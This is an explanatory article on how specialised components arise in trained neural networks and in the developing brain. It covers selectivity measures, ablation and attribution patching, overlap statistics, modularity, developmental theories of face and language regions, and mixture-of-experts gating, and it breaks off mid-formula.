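# How specialised components emerge in trained neural networks and how easily they can be localised

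## What is a specialised component, and how do researchers find one?

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights automatically, and no engineer decides which part of the network will handle French and which will handle arithmetic. A *component* is any identifiable part of a network, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a group of these. Researchers who examine trained networks often find *specialised components*, which contribute much more to one kind of task or input than to others. These components arise during training, but researchers usually try to locate them in the finished network, and whether they can find and cleanly remove one depends a good deal on what they measure.

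### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, whose output is the neuron's activity. One common function, the ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and then alternates between two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while MLP blocks, made of ordinary neurons, process each position separately. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe a shared channel that links them, called the residual stream. Each component reads from this channel and adds its output back to it, so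 any component can influence any later one. The layout therefore gives little help with *localisation*, the search for a small set of components that a function mainly depends on.

During training, the network makes predictions, and a number called the loss measures how bad they are. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples, so any specialisation among the network's parts is a by-product of lowering the loss.

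### Four meanings of "neurons for Spanish"

The statement that a network has neurons for Spanish can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The neurons may be *selective*, meaning they respond more strongly to Spanish text than to other text. Researchers can establish this by recording the neurons' activity, but recordings alone can't establish that the network uses that activity. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind. Tang and colleagues selected language-specific neurons by how readily each language activates them, and reported that switching these neurons off harmed the network's performance in the corresponding language. Le and Li later tested neurons chosen by the same method and found a language-specific effect close to zero.

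Researchers may instead be able to *decode* the language from the network's activity using a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activities as input and predicts the language. A probe can succeed even where no single neuron is selective, because it pools many slight differences. Suppose each of 400 neurons responds slightly more to physics questions than to biology questions, by a tenth of its random variation from one question to the next. A prediction from one such neuron would be right about 52% of the time. If the neurons vary independently, a prediction from the sum of all 400 would be right about 84% of the time. In three real language models, Armstrong and colleagues found that a probe identified a question's subject area with more than 85% accuracy, even though none of 939,008 neurons had over 60% of its activity in response to a single subject area.

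*Causal necessity* is a stronger property. A component is causally necessary for a task if removing it lowers performance on that task. A necessary component is not always specialised, since a component that every task depends on is necessary for Spanish too. If removing a component does not lower performance, that does not show the network was not using it, because a second component may be able to do the same job, which is called redundancy.

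*Structural modularity* means that a group of neurons is densely connected internally and sparsely connected to the rest of the network. Researchers can identify it from the weights without running the network. *Functional modularity* means that different groups of units carry out different functions, and researchers cannot determine whether it exists by inspecting the connections.

### Why one neuron may serve many purposes

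Specialised components are harder to find because neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several different things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features (recognisable properties of the input) than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

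In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can benefit from letting features share dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

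Features that share dimensions interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. A feature active at strength 1 therefore produces an apparent activity of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. A ReLU with a suitable offset can filter out this interference as long as the neighbouring features are inactive, which they usually are when features are rare. Common features would often be active together, which is why sparsity matters so much in the experiment.

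Superposition makes it harder to remove a function, because deleting one neuron damages every feature that shares it, and a feature spread over many neurons survives the loss of any one of them. It remains uncertain how closely the small networks resemble large ones. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

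### Domain share: a measure of selectivity

Armstrong and colleagues measure selectivity with what they call the domain share. They run a model on text from several domains, for instance English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and record the average size of each neuron's activity in each domain, ignoring its sign. The share is then

share of domain d = (mean activity in d) ÷ (sum of the mean activities in all domains).

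For example, a neuron with mean activities of 6, 2, 1 and 1 in four domains would have a share of 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 for the first domain. A neuron with no preference would have a share of 0.25 for each.

A neuron's share doesn't measure how strongly it fires or what its firing does. Activities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, for example, also give a share of 0.6. The share also depends on which domains the researcher compares. If the last two domains are dropped from the invented example, the same neuron's share rises to 0.75. With only two domains, a share of 0.6 would be a slight preference, since a neuron equally active in both already scores 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity, because these are active in every domain and removing them harms performance in every domain.

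### Ablation, and what to put in the gap

Researchers test whether a component is necessary through *ablation*, in which they disable the component and measure how far performance falls. The network cannot run without some value in place of the component's activity, so researchers must choose a replacement, and their choice affects what the experiment measures.

Imagine a neuron that helps a model choose between "is" and "are". Its activity is 6 after a plural subject and 4 after a singular one, and the two are equally common. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0, a value it never takes on real sentences. The later layers then receive an input unlike those they met in training, which may cause some of the drop in performance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) makes this objection to zero ablation for most networks. Mean ablation sets the activity to the average, 5. This removes the difference between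 singular and plural but keeps whatever the constant level of 5 contributes to later layers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) states the general rule that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the reference inputs, which are the inputs used to compute the average. The choice of reference inputs therefore matters. If they were all plural sentences, the average would be 6, and the ablation would change nothing on a plural sentence.

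Counterfactual ablation runs the model on "The keys on the table" but sets the neuron's activity to 4, its value on "The key on the table", so the neuron supplies evidence for the wrong verb. The related method of resample ablation takes the replacement value from some other input and averages the effects over many draws. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a version in which an optimisation procedure picks the constant replacement value.

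The choice of replacement value considerably changes the size of the result. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared three options in one 32-billion-parameter model. They ablated the neurons important for one language task and tested the model on other language tasks. Accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points with counterfactual ablation, 8.5 with zero ablation and 6.2 with mean ablation. All three methods did more harm within a domain than across domains, so the qualitative conclusion held. But if one study reports a drop of 20 points and another a drop of 6, the difference may come only from the replacement value. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in small image-recognition networks, so it isn't safe to assume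 that zero ablation always does more.

### Attribution patching: a cheap estimate

Exact ablation requires running the model once for each component on each prompt. This is manageable for attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how Michel and colleagues tested all 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, and found that most contributed little. The models that Han and colleagues studied each have between about 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons, which is too many to ablate one at a time.

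Attribution patching replaces the many runs with an estimate. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward runs and one backward pass suffice to score every component on a pair of prompts. In the version that Han and colleagues use, the score of a neuron is

attribution = (activity on the original input − activity on the alternative input) × gradient.

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with the neuron's activity. A neuron scores high only if both factors are large. In the "keys" and "key" example, many neurons respond differently to the two nouns, but those whose activity doesn't affect the verb have a gradient near zero and so score low.

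The formula extends a straight line from a single point, so it is inaccurate where the true relation curves. Suppose the preference for the right answer equals the square of a neuron's activity, and the activity is 3 on the original input and 1 on the alternative. Replacing 3 with 1 lowers the preference from 9 to 1, a loss of 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the attribution score is (3 − 1) × 6 = 12, which is 50% more than the true loss. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for curvature. That term is 4 here, and 12 − 4 = 8, the true loss. They also propose a warning sign, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first estimate. Here it is 4 ÷ 12, or about 0.33; a value near 1 would mean that the error may be as large as the estimate.

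The errors can be serious in real networks. An early test in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between components. It found a weak relation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as they should have been. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, not to the component's own curve. Correcting only for the component's own curve gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The error may be concentrated in a few places, since *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds 80% of it in four components of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

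Another reason for caution is that different estimates disagree. When Li and Subramani applied two gradient-based methods to the same tasks, the methods selected sets of heads and MLP blocks with an average overlap of only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the methods, applied to two *different* tasks, produced sets with an overlap of 0.56. So the choice of method can affect the list of important components more than the task does. Attribution scores seem best suited to drawing up a shortlist that is then tested by ablation, which is how Han and colleagues use them.

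### Overlap, and how much to expect by chance

The overlap in these comparisons is the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of components that two sets share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Two sets of 100 neurons with 20 in common have an index of 20 ÷ 180, or about 11%. The index ranges from zero for sets with nothing in common to 100% for identical sets.

A low index does not by itself show that two sets are separate, because small random sets hardly overlap either. Let each of two sets hold a fraction p of all N neurons, picked at random. They share p²N neurons on average, and together they cover 2pN − p²N. Dividing one by the other gives an expected overlap of about

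p ÷ (2 − p).

When p is 0.1%, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.05%. For example, in a hypothetical network of a million neurons, two random sets of 1,000 would share about one of the 1,999 distinct neurons they contain.

Han and colleagues select the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and report an average overlap of 3.0% between tasks from different domains, which they describe as largely distinct sets. Most of the neurons do differ, but the overlap is about sixty times what random selection would yield. They do not make this comparison themselves; it is inferred from their numbers. If important neurons of every kind sit in the same few layers, the pool is effectively smaller and chance alone would produce more overlap. For instance, if both sets came from the same tenth of the network, the expected overlap would be about 0.5%, still well below 3.0%.

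An overlap below the level expected by chance can also be misleading. Armstrong and colleagues select 2% of neurons for each language and find an overlap of less than 0.3%, where the formula predicts about 1%. Part of this apparent separation comes from how they select the neurons. Each neuron's shares add up to 1, so a neuron with a high share for Spanish cannot also have a high share for Chinese, and the ranking tends to push the sets apart whatever the network does. This explanation is again an inference, but their data support it. The sets for academic subjects overlap just as little in most cases, although removing those sets causes no clear subject-specific damage.

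### Damage matrices and double dissociation

A *damage matrix* compares the effects of removing different sets of components, whereas overlap compares which neurons the sets contain. Each row is a set of removed components, each column is a tested domain, and each cell gives the resulting loss of performance. For text prediction, researchers often measure this loss in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. An increase of one nat means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

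Removing anything from a network tends to do some harm, so the figures need a control. The usual one is a random set of the same size. In an invented experiment, removing set A lowers accuracy by 23 points on task 1 and by 5 on task 2, and removing set B lowers it by 5 points on task 1 and by 19 on task 2. Random sets of equal size cost 3 points on task 1 and 4 on task 2. Subtracting the random damage leaves this matrix:

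| Removed set | Net loss on task 1 | Net loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (selected for task 1) | 20 | 1 |
| B (selected for task 2) | 2 | 15 |

The diagonal cells, where the removed set matches the tested task, average 17.5, and the others average 1.5. The ratio between these averages is about 11.7. Armstrong and colleagues use the same kind of ratio to summarise how selective the damage is.

The ratio is sensitive to small changes when the off-diagonal average is small. Here, subtracting a random control of a few points nearly triples it from 4.2 (21 ÷ 5). When the off-diagonal average is close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value: the three models of Armstrong and colleagues had off-diagonal averages of −0.012, −0.060 and +0.006 nats, and their ratios ranged from 37 to 595. Li and Subramani prefer a difference, the specificity gap, which is the loss on a task from removing its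 own set minus the average loss on that task from removing the sets of other tasks. In the invented matrix, the gap is 18 points for task 1 and 14 for task 2, and subtracting the random control does not change it.

A good control should resemble the set it is compared with. Li and Subramani match the type of component as well as the number, since taking out an entire MLP block removes much more of the model than taking out one attention head. The result also depends on which random set is drawn. Armstrong and colleagues used a single draw throughout each experiment, and in one model, removing random neurons raised the score on 150 mathematics problems from 30.7% to 36.0%. They reasonably attribute the rise to sampling variability, but it shows how much noise a control can add to every figure computed from it.

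The invented matrix also contains a *double dissociation*: damage to A harms task 1 more than task 2, while damage to B does the reverse. Neuropsychologists developed this reasoning for patients with brain injuries. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) gives the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. The paper defines a double dissociation more strictly, requiring each lesion to leave the other function intact.

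If the experimenter removed only A, task 1 might suffer more because it is more fragile and any damage would affect it more. Fragility cannot explain why removing B hurts task 2 more, so the second result strengthens the evidence. Han and colleagues give an example in which a model answers a question about the ageing of rubber bands. With its language neurons disabled, the model gave the right physics in faulty grammar, and with its physical-reasoning neurons disabled, it gave wrong physics in good grammar. This is a single question, chosen to illustrate their larger set of ablations. Even a well-supported double dissociation shows only that the two functions depend on A and B to different degrees, and Ramminger and colleagues report a long dispute over whether it justifies inferring separate modules.

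### Measuring the wiring

The standard measure of structural modularity is *Q*, which the physicist Mark Newman introduced for networks of every kind. *Q* is the fraction of connections that fall inside groups minus the fraction that would fall there if the network were rewired at random, with each neuron keeping its number of connections. A value of zero means the network has no more grouping than chance would produce.

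Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, work the measure out for two groups of equal size. Every neuron connects to all the neurons in its own group, and only a fraction c of the possible connections between the groups exists. Then

Q = ½ × (1 − c) ÷ (1 + c).

An invented network with two groups of ten neurons shows where the formula comes from. If neurons can connect to themselves, each group has 10 × 10 = 100 internal connections, for a total of 200. Another 200 connections could run between the groups, and if c is 0.1, 20 of them exist. The network then has 220 connections, of which 200 are internal, a fraction of about 0.91. Random rewiring would leave half of the connections internal. Q is the difference between these two fractions, about 0.41.

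For g groups of equal size, the highest value Q can reach is 1 − 1/g. A Q of 0.41 is therefore close to the maximum of 0.5 for two groups but less than half the maximum of 0.9 for ten. Béna and Goodman found that a network can have a Q close to the maximum without dividing its labour between the groups. In their networks, a Q of 0.35, at which about 18% of the possible connections between the groups exist, was compatible with little or no functional specialisation.

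## How do developmental theories explain specialised regions in the brain?

The adult human brain also has specialised parts. Damage to certain areas of the left hemisphere impairs language, and the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the right hemisphere, responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Developmental scientists disagree about whether such regions exist before a child has any experience or form as the child learns. Some explain specialisation by competition during learning, which researchers can test in artificial networks as well as in brains.

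### Innate modules, equal potential and emergence

A theory of specialised regions has to explain two facts that seem to conflict. Thomas and Richardson, in *Atypical representational change*, point out that broadly the same brain areas serve the same functions in most adults, which suggests some kind of plan. Yet children who suffer brain damage early in life often recover abilities in the normal range, which suggests that other areas could have served those functions. Researchers still dispute how uniform adult brains are and how complete the recovery is.

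*Innate modularity* is the view that the brain's division of labour comes before experience. The modern idea of a module comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A module in his sense handles one kind of input and has no access to the rest of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor limited modules to perception and similar processes, while later nativists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended them to reasoning. Nativists can accept that experience may supply a module's content, such as the words of a language. In the *maturational* version, each region comes into use as its circuits mature, on a schedule that genes largely set.

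Nativists find support in developmental disorders that impair some abilities more than others. People with Williams syndrome are relatively good at language and recognising faces but poor at spatial and number tasks, as if some modules had failed and others had not. Temple and Clahsen (2002, cited by Thomas and Richardson) argued that no disorder had yet shown a fundamentally different organisation of functions. Annette Karmiloff-Smith had suggested in 1998 that standard tests are too coarse to detect such a difference, since a child can reach a normal score in an unusual way.

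*Equipotentiality*, the opposite extreme, is the view that every area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is equally able to perform every cognitive function at birth. It easily explains recovery but doesn't explain why adult brains are so uniform.

Karmiloff-Smith took a position between the two, *neuroconstructivism*, which holds that specialised regions are a product of development. Mark Johnson's theory of *interactive specialisation* applies this idea to the relations between brain regions. In his theory, a region acquires its role partly by interacting with other regions, and not only by maturing on its own. In *New Developments in Neuroconstructivism*, Mareschal, Thomas and Johnson treat this theory as one part of a wider framework that also covers cells, the body and the social environment.

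### From weak biases to narrow roles

On the emergent account, the cortex starts out slightly uneven. Areas differ in their types of neuron, the density of their connections and how readily their neurons fire. These differences make an area somewhat better suited to certain computations, which theorists call *domain relevance*, but they do not give it built-in knowledge. For example, Bates and Roe proposed that the left temporal lobe is better than the right at the fine distinctions needed to recognise speech sounds. This advantage would help a child learn any language, but it does not include knowledge of words or grammar.

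Wiring also biases which areas specialise in which functions. Auditory areas receive rich input from the ears, so they, rather than visual areas, will usually specialise in processing sound. Thomas and Richardson stress that this would happen even if visual areas could process sound just as well.

Because these biases are so weak, many areas respond to the same input at first. A region that will later prefer faces may respond to faces and other objects alike. *Intelligence as a Developing Function* describes these areas as having poorly defined functions that become specific through competition between neurons.

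Competition here means that one area's activity grows at the expense of another's. Learning in the brain depends on activity, so the area that responds most strongly to an input also changes most, which strengthens its response the next time. A small initial advantage can therefore grow large. Mareschal and colleagues suggest that areas may also inhibit one another directly, and that the loss of some connections then isolates a winning area from its neighbours. Each area ends up responding to a narrower range of inputs, and each task activates fewer areas.

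Thomas and Richardson ask why, on this account, an area that can take over a function after damage did not serve that function all along. They answer that a better-placed area won the competition for it first. The losing area may still be able to perform the function, but less efficiently. According to Mareschal and colleagues, areas also cooperate, and the balance between cooperation and competition determines whether the brain develops specialised or redundant areas.

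### Words in the infant brain

Language provides the clearest early example of narrowing. Mills, Coffey-Corina and Neville (1997), as summarised by Thomas and Richardson, measured infants' event-related potentials (voltage changes at the scalp that follow a stimulus). At 13 to 17 months, single words produced responses over both hemispheres. At 20 months, the responses were mainly over the left hemisphere and covered a smaller area.

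The shift to the left correlated more strongly with how well children understood words than with their age. This is evidence against a maturational timetable tied strictly to age, but weaker evidence against maturation in general, because children whose brains mature faster might both understand more words and show the shift sooner.

Nobody knows what initially biases language towards the left side of the brain. About 95% of adults process grammar and meaning mostly on the left, but the left temporal plane, a region near the auditory cortex, is larger than the right in only 65% of people. Anatomical differences of this kind therefore can't be the whole explanation. The adult pattern also changes with age. In a brain-imaging study of 121 right-handed people aged 5 to 63, Szaflarski and colleagues found that language became more left-sided until some point between the ages of 25 and 35, then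 began to spread across both hemispheres again.

The adult evidence also shows that a brain area can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Damage to the left hemisphere often causes aphasia, a loss of language, while damage to the right does not. Yet brain scans show that the matching areas on the right are also active during some language tasks, though less strongly. Scans alone would therefore make language seem less localised than the effects of damage suggest.

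### Faces: pruning or tuning?

A region can come to prefer faces in two ways. Its response to faces may grow while its response to other things stays the same, or its response to other things may also shrink. Zhu, Bhatt and Joseph (2016), in *Pruning or tuning?*, treat the shrinking as the sign of competition, since a maturational theory could explain growth without shrinking.

They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Their participants were 21 children aged 5 to 8, 19 children aged 9 to 11, and 51 adults, who looked at photographs of faces, objects and textures. The researchers picked 14 regions that preferred faces in 25 of the adults and computed two indices for each region in each person:

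face index = (response to faces − average response to objects and textures) ÷ largest of the three responses.

The object index swaps the roles of faces and objects, and both indices include an adjustment for negative responses.

No region showed a reliable preference for faces in the younger children. In seven regions, including the fusiform face area, the face index rose with age and the object index did not reliably change. In four others, the face index rose and the object index fell. Only three of the seven and two of the four met the usual standard of statistical significance throughout, and the rest were marginal. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the brain uses both routes, with pruning in regions that do more basic perceptual or motor work.

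The object index can fall without any pruning, however, because its formula includes the response to faces. Suppose a region in a child responds at 4 to faces, 4 to objects and 0 to textures. Both indices are then (4 − 2) ÷ 4 = 0.5. If the response to faces doubles to 8 in adulthood and nothing else changes, the face index rises to (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the object index falls to (4 − 4) ÷ 8 = 0. This fall looks like pruning, although the region's response to objects has not changed. The domain share has a similar weakness, because a neuron's shares always add up to 1.

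The emergent account implies that future face regions respond to faces before they prefer them. Consistent with this, an earlier study by Joseph and colleagues (2011), described by Mareschal and colleagues, found that every region that preferred faces in adults already responded to them in children. But Zhu and colleagues detected no reliable response to faces in the younger children's amygdala, thalamus or superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in social perception. That looks more like regions switching on late, although a study of 21 young children could easily miss a weak response.

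The other complication is that some children may already have small, highly selective patches in slightly different places, which disappear when researchers average over a region defined from adults' brains. When Zhu and colleagues searched each person's own fusiform gyrus for points that clearly preferred faces, they found some in eight of the younger children, and the children's face index at those points was higher than the adults'. The patches were tiny, though, with fewer than ten points in seven of the eight children, and selecting only points that pass a strict threshold tends to exaggerate how selective they are.

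Tansey and colleagues (2024) reviewed 94 fMRI studies of visual development to see which pattern is more common. As Mareschal and colleagues report, most of the studies showed responses growing in size, extent or selectivity with age. Very few showed a region appearing fully formed. Studies found declining responses only in some areas of research, such as faces and motion. Tansey and colleagues treated growth together with decline as the signature of interactive specialisation, so they found only partial support for it and none for the maturational model.

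Mareschal and colleagues, who include the founder of interactive specialisation, object that the theory never required previously specialised areas to lose their tuning. They also accept that a region could specialise through a growing response to faces alone. But if a decline is optional, most of the evidence for the theory consists of growing selectivity, which rival theories also predict. All sides seem to agree that fMRI does not show competition directly. Tansey and colleagues caution that such age trends are necessary but not sufficient evidence for the theory, and Mareschal and colleagues suggest methods that track the direction of influence between regions.

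Adult regions may also look sharper than they are partly because of how researchers measure them. Imaging studies often subtract the activity in one condition from that in another. Mareschal and colleagues imagine researchers looking for the brain's representation of Dalmatians by subtracting the response to other dogs. The subtraction leaves a small spot and removes the large network that represents dogs in general, although recognising a Dalmatian depends on both. The attribution scores used on language models share this property, because they too start from a difference between two inputs.

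### Does earlier connectivity shape later roles?

Interactive specialisation implies that brain regions become more selective partly because of exchanges between them, so growing selectivity alone is not enough to establish the theory. The best tests follow the same children over time, and their results are mixed.

Battista, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms of interactive specialization and emergence of functional brain circuits*, scanned 30 children repeatedly between the ages of 7 and 14 while they checked sums such as 2 + 4 = 6. The researchers measured how closely activity in other regions tracked activity in the left intraparietal sulcus, which is important for judging quantity, during the task. As the children grew older, this connectivity weakened for prefrontal regions that support effortful thinking and strengthened for the right parietal cortex and a visual region.

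Battista and colleagues expected activity in the connected regions to change along with connectivity, but it did not change with age in any of them. This counts against a tight link between activity and connectivity, but it doesn't refute the theory, because a region could become more selective without its overall activity changing.

Mathur, Wang and Booth (2025), in *Earlier connectivity and specialization predict longitudinal changes in phonological and semantic specialization*, tested the causal order more directly. They had usable scans of 32 children at both age 7 and age 9. In one task the children judged whether two spoken words shared a sound, and in another whether the words were related in meaning. The researchers measured a region's specialisation for sound by how much more it responded in the sound task than in the meaning task.

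Connectivity between a frontal region and a temporal region at age 7 did predict how specialised the temporal region was for sound at age 9 (p = 0.02). Adding it to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained from 7% to 24%. But the coefficient was negative, so children with stronger connectivity at 7 had less specialisation at 9. Mathur and colleagues suggest that these children may rely for longer on broad, integrated processing. They count the result as support for the theory, but the support is weak, since a positive coefficient would presumably have counted too.

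The rest of the evidence from this study is even weaker. Connectivity had a significant effect in only one of four preregistered tests (tests the researchers had committed to in advance), the one for sound. Multiplying that result's p-value by four, the simplest correction for running several tests, gives 0.08. Connectivity predicted specialisation for meaning only in a supplementary analysis that used the same brain regions at both ages, and the coefficient was again negative. Six further models, which used connectivity with the wider language network, showed no effect.

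In *Early Phonological Neural Specialization Predicts Later Growth in Word Reading Skills*, Yamasaki, McGregor and Booth (2021) examined whether specialisation helps children learn. They measured specialisation in 30 children aged 5 to 6 and their progress in reading two years later. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under a given model than under one with no predictors. The factor for specialisation was 0.56, slightly in favour of no effect. In an exploratory analysis that added ten children, controlled for age and redefined progress, the factor was 0.51 for specialisation alone, 14.8 for language test scores and 23.7 for both together. Specialisation for sound was a significant predictor in the combined model, but most of that model's improvement over the one with no predictors came from the test scores.

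Reading provides better evidence, because writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a module for it. *How to capture developmental brain dynamics* describes a study in which Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues scanned ten children before, during and after their first year of learning to read. The region that came to prefer written words had previously shown a weak preference for tools, which stopped developing once the children began to read. The sample was small, but the study tracked this change within the same brains, which comparisons between age groups cannot do. Mathur and colleagues cite another study in which connectivity at age 5, before the children could read, predicted where the word region would lie at age 8. Both results fit the idea that existing connections help determine which area takes on a new role.

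Brain regions can also regroup with little change in overall modularity. *Functional Brain Networks Develop from a “Local to Distributed” Organization* (Fair, Cohen and colleagues, 2009) examined correlations between 34 brain regions in 210 people aged 7 to 31 who were resting in a scanner. Newman's Q, which measures how strongly a network divides into groups, was high at every age and changed little. But in children, regions mostly grouped with their neighbours in the same lobe, while in adults they grouped with distant regions that serve the same function.

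### What can nativists still say?

Striking evidence for the nativist view comes from a single patient, a boy who suffered brain damage when he was one day old. At 16, he had severe trouble recognising faces but not other objects. Farah and colleagues concluded that the genome specifies separate brain areas for recognising faces and objects before any visual experience. If any suitable area could learn to recognise faces, one might expect another area to have learned to recognise them in those 16 years.

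Zhu and colleagues answer that the fusiform face area also responds to chess positions and to "Greebles", a family of invented objects, in people who have become experts at telling them apart. This shows that the area does not respond only to faces, but it does not explain why the boy never recovered, which is a question about causal necessity. A better reply may be that his damage affected both hemispheres, so the matching area on the other side could not take over. On the emergent account, an area can acquire a function only if it is somewhat suited to it and receives the relevant input.

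Fodor wrote in 1998 that nobody knows whether the infant brain is plastic in ways that affect the architecture of the mind. Dudek made a bolder claim, predicting in 2001 that scientists would find a unique gene for every distinct area of the cortex. But Mareschal and colleagues report that gene activity varies gradually across the cortex and does not line up neatly with functional areas. Simon Baron-Cohen proposed a smaller set of innate modules, simpler than those of adults, that join together during development. This proposal is harder to test against the emergent account, because both allow for adult modules that were not present at birth.

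Experiments on animals show how flexible the cortex can be. Mice normally see two colours, but when researchers altered a gene so that the animals' eyes could also detect red light, their brains learned to use this signal, which was new to mice. In very young animals, neurons transplanted from a visual area to a touch area took on the properties of their new surroundings. These findings make it unlikely that the cortex comes with fixed content. They provide less evidence about whether genes fix the *location* of regions, and Mareschal and colleagues accept that genes strongly specify where sensory input arrives and where motor signals leave.

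Kamps and colleagues (2020) studied connectivity in young infants and found that the regions that later prefer faces were already connected to the part of the visual cortex that handles the centre of gaze, while those that later prefer scenes were connected to the part that handles peripheral vision. They concluded that innate connectivity comes before specialised function. Mareschal and colleagues argue that their theory has always been about constraints like these, and that "that which is inevitable need not be innate". Both sides accept the early wiring and its influence, but they disagree about whether wiring that reliably leads to a face region counts as an innate face module.

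Thomas and Richardson consider the possibility that competition produces the same arrangement under almost any conditions, including most genetic disorders. Its results would then look much like those of a built-in plan. The theories would still differ on what happens when the starting conditions change. Scientists can rarely change those conditions in children, but they can change them freely in artificial networks.

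### Predictions for artificial networks

Developmental theorists already use small artificial networks to check whether their proposed mechanisms could work. Applying their claims to large networks trained for practical purposes is an inference, as are the tests suggested here.

Developmental theorists state that early activity in the cortex is non-specific. Researchers can look for the same pattern in a neural network's checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Low selectivity in the earliest checkpoints would be weak evidence, since a component with random weights is unlikely to respond selectively to one domain. A more demanding test is to ablate a component at successive checkpoints and see whether it is useful for several tasks before it narrows to one.

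**Components narrow as others take over.** This claim also comes from the theorists themselves, although Mareschal and colleagues do not insist that a specialising region must lose its other responses. Researchers can record a network's activities directly instead of relying on an index that mixes the responses together. They can also test whether competition causes the narrowing by disabling one component partway through training. If it does, the component's rival should end up with a broader role than it would otherwise have had.

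**Small early differences determine which component takes on which role.** Theorists attribute these differences in the brain to how well an area suits a computation and to its access to input. Unequal access should matter less in a transformer, because all the attention heads in a layer read from the same residual stream. The initial advantage would then have to come mainly from the random starting weights. If so, the same roles should tend to appear in the same components when networks start from the same weights, even if the order of the training data differs, and changing the starting weights should move the roles to other components.

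Thomas and Richardson say that brain areas that lose the competition for a domain may still process it, but less efficiently. By inference, the same leftover ability in a neural network should make ablation results harder to interpret. For example, a network might score 95% on a task with components A and B, 75% with only B, and 50%, the level of guessing, with neither. Removing A would lower the score by only 20 points, although A and B together account for 45. Removing B alone would not lower the score, so B would appear to play no part in the task.

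The size of this effect depends on whether the leftover ability can be used without further learning. In adults, the left hemisphere appears to inhibit matching language areas on the right, and damage to the left releases them. An artificial component inhibited in this way would compensate as soon as the component inhibiting it was removed. But part of the recovery after early brain damage may come from new learning, which a standard ablation experiment doesn't allow. A component that could relearn a task but can't yet perform it would therefore not reduce the measured damage.

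## Can competition during learning create specialised components?

Researchers can build competition into an artificial network's learning rule to test whether it makes components specialise. Brain scans can't show this directly for brain regions. In simulations, competition can divide work even between components that start out almost identical. The division is more reliable when the components differ from the start. Some forms of competition leave one component doing nearly all the work.

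### Experts and a gate

A single network that learns several different tasks often learns slowly, because weight changes that help with one task interfere with another. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, proposed a system of several small networks, called experts, which all receive the same input. Another network, the gate, also receives the input and gives each expert a weight. If xᵢ is the gate's raw score for expert i, that expert's weight is

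pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The gate's weights for the experts always add up to 1, so one expert can gain weight only if others lose it. Nobody specifies which expert should handle which inputs.

Whether the experts divide the work depends on how the system measures its error. Let d be the target output and oᵢ the output of expert i. Earlier systems blended the experts' outputs and measured the error of the blend:

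E = ‖d − Σᵢ pᵢoᵢ‖²  (blended error)

Each expert then learns to correct whatever error the others leave, so many experts end up contributing to every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead treated the weights as probabilities. The system picks a single expert at random, and the error is the average over the possible picks:

E = Σᵢ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²  (expected error)

Each expert now has to produce the whole answer by itself. This version works, but they got better results with a third:

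E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)  (log error)

The gradient of the log error with respect to expert i's output is −hᵢ(d − oᵢ), where

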